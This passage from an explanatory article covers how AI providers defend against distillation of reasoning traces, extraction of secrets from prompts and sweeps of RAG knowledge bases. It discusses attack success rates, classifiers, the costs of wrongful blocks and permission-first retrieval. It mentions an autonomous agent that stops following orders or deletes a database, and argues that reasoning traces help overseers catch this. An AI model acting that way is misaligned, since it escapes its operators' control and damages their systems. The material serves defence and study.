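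Comparing the two rows suggests that binding may explain much of the larger improvement in prevention. Binding mainly protects reasoning from earlier questions, where the attack success rate fell by a factor of 270. The rate fell by a factor of about 25 for the current question, where protection depends mostly on the model's training and the classifiers. The test can't measure binding's exact share, because OpenAI changed the model and several defences at once.

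Some attempts in a large campaign will succeed even if the success rate is very low. At its height in July, the campaign made 16,000 attempts in two days. About 8,600 of them would succeed at a success rate of 54.0%, and 32 would at 0.2%. An attacker who found out which 32 had worked would try to repeat them, so OpenAI also needs to detect and ban the accounts involved.

### What legitimate users pay

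Anthropic's false-positive rate of under 0.1% is an average, and wrongful blocks can affect some customers much more than others. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the reasoning-extraction filter often reacts to a fixed part of an application's prompt, such as a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering or an output field called "reasoning". Developers have used such instructions for years to get better answers. A company with one in its template could have many requests blocked at once, while most other customers are unaffected. These blocks might not count as false positives, since the prompts do ask for reasoning.

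Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that its filters block before any output in three categories, including reasoning extraction. These requests also count towards the customer's rate limit. In June, Anthropic had told developers that they would pay no token costs in most cases where Claude Fable 5 declined a request and another model took over. It says the new charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and applies only where it measures few false positives. Honest developers can ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer instead, and can contact support if the filter still blocks them, but they still pay for the requests that were blocked before they fixed the problem.

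Binding reasoning to its conversation causes different problems, which affect agents that edit the conversation. Many agents shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Any of these edits can now cause an error or discard the model's reasoning. If the reasoning is discarded, the model has to redo it, which takes longer, uses more tokens and can make the answer worse. Both companies recommend adding new messages without rewriting old ones, and each offers its own way to shorten conversations. Anthropic adds that unchanged conversations let the API reuse earlier computation, which lowers costs and response times. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

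Resellers also need OpenAI's prior approval. Rules that took effect on 20 November require it for any service that gives third parties direct access to the company's models, 日本時事新聞 reports. A company that only builds the models into its own application, such as the support assistant, doesn't need it.

Providers lose money too. According to 许, Anthropic says it has lost "meaningful" revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. The company argues that this gives the industry a bad incentive, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Giving up this revenue makes the effort more credible, but it isn't evidence that the estimated reduction is accurate.

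Checks also add delay. If the classifier takes 20 milliseconds and the judge takes a second, the two-stage filter described earlier adds an average of about 80 milliseconds per request. The 6% of requests that go to the judge wait more than a second, and most of those requests come from honest users. An output check that holds back the whole answer can be more noticeable, because users no longer see the text appear as the model writes it. CanaryRAG reduces this delay by checking short stretches at a time, but if a leak only becomes recognisable over several paragraphs, part of it would reach the user before the check stopped it.

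Session and account checks reduce users' privacy because the operator has to store information about what people ask. A database of support conversations can include health problems and home addresses, and it becomes another target for theft. Customers sometimes have to let the operator store more of their data to have fewer requests blocked. For example, Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser limits on cybersecurity requests only if they enable data retention.

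Some checks need much less data. A passage count requires only an account number and the identifiers of the retrieved documents. Software can recognise the same prompt sent from many accounts by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, instead of the text itself. Changing one word changes the hash completely, though, so finding paraphrases requires the messages or their embeddings, which the operator should delete after a fixed period.

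### Whether users need to see the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning also has drawbacks for its users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always a reliable record, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Without it, a bad process may run longer before anyone notices.

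Both companies show users summaries of the reasoning and withhold the full text because, they say, other models can learn from it. In an OpenAI experiment described by 日本時事新聞, researchers trained two copies of one model on a stronger model's coding and defensive security work, one with the full reasoning and the other with summaries. After further training and with the largest allowance of tokens for thinking, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws, and the other scored 26.2%. With a much smaller allowance, the copy trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Anthropic found a similar gap with its own model's reasoning. 许 reports that a student model trained on the full text scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

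These results support the companies' claim that full reasoning is valuable to a distiller, at least when the new model can think at length. They also show that a model can still learn a lot from summaries. But they don't resolve O'Shei's objection, because a summary could omit exactly what would have warned the user. Operators can partly make up for this by logging every tool call, which records what an agent did, even if not why. Sometimes that is too late, because an agent's reasoning may mention deleting a database before the agent tries it, whereas the tool call comes at the moment of deletion. The application therefore has to hold risky calls for approval.

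### Controls that leave less to detect

Secrets are safest when the model never receives them. If the support assistant needs a password to issue refunds, the model can write a tool call with only the order number and the amount, and ordinary code can add the password before sending the call to the refund system. The password then doesn't need to be in the system prompt, so an attacker can't get it by asking the model, in any language.

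Deleting a secret from a conversation can make Claude's later answers worse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide says that developers who delete secrets or personal data must also delete all the model's reasoning from that point on, or the API may reject the changed conversation. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning.

Document permissions limit what a sweep can reach. A RAG application can enforce them in four steps:

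1. The login system identifies the user and the groups the user belongs to.
2. Each passage in the knowledge base carries a list of groups that may read it.
3. The search considers only passages that the user's groups may read.
4. The application gives the model the best matches among those passages.

The permission check comes first because an application that picked the five closest passages and then removed the forbidden ones might leave a customer with none, even if the sixth-closest passage was public and answered the question. Checking first also means the model never receives staff documents during a customer's session, so no wording or encoding can extract them. If 4,000 of the 10,000 passages are staff-only, a customer can copy at most the other 6,000, which the company has decided customers may read. An attacker would have to steal an employee's account to reach the rest.

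Limits on destinations, such as the lists of allowed servers described earlier, do the same for tools. For example, the assistant could be allowed to email only the address on the customer's account or, when an employee is using it, only colleagues and approved suppliers. An employee who wants to write to a new supplier must then add the address first or send the message by hand. The limit doesn't protect against an attacker who controls an approved supplier's mailbox.

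Permissions also don't stop people from misusing data they are allowed to read. An employee who is about to join a competitor can copy thousands of documents one question at a time, and only the passage count is likely to reveal it. Distillation is even harder to prevent, because a provider can hide its model's reasoning but has to give paying customers the answers.
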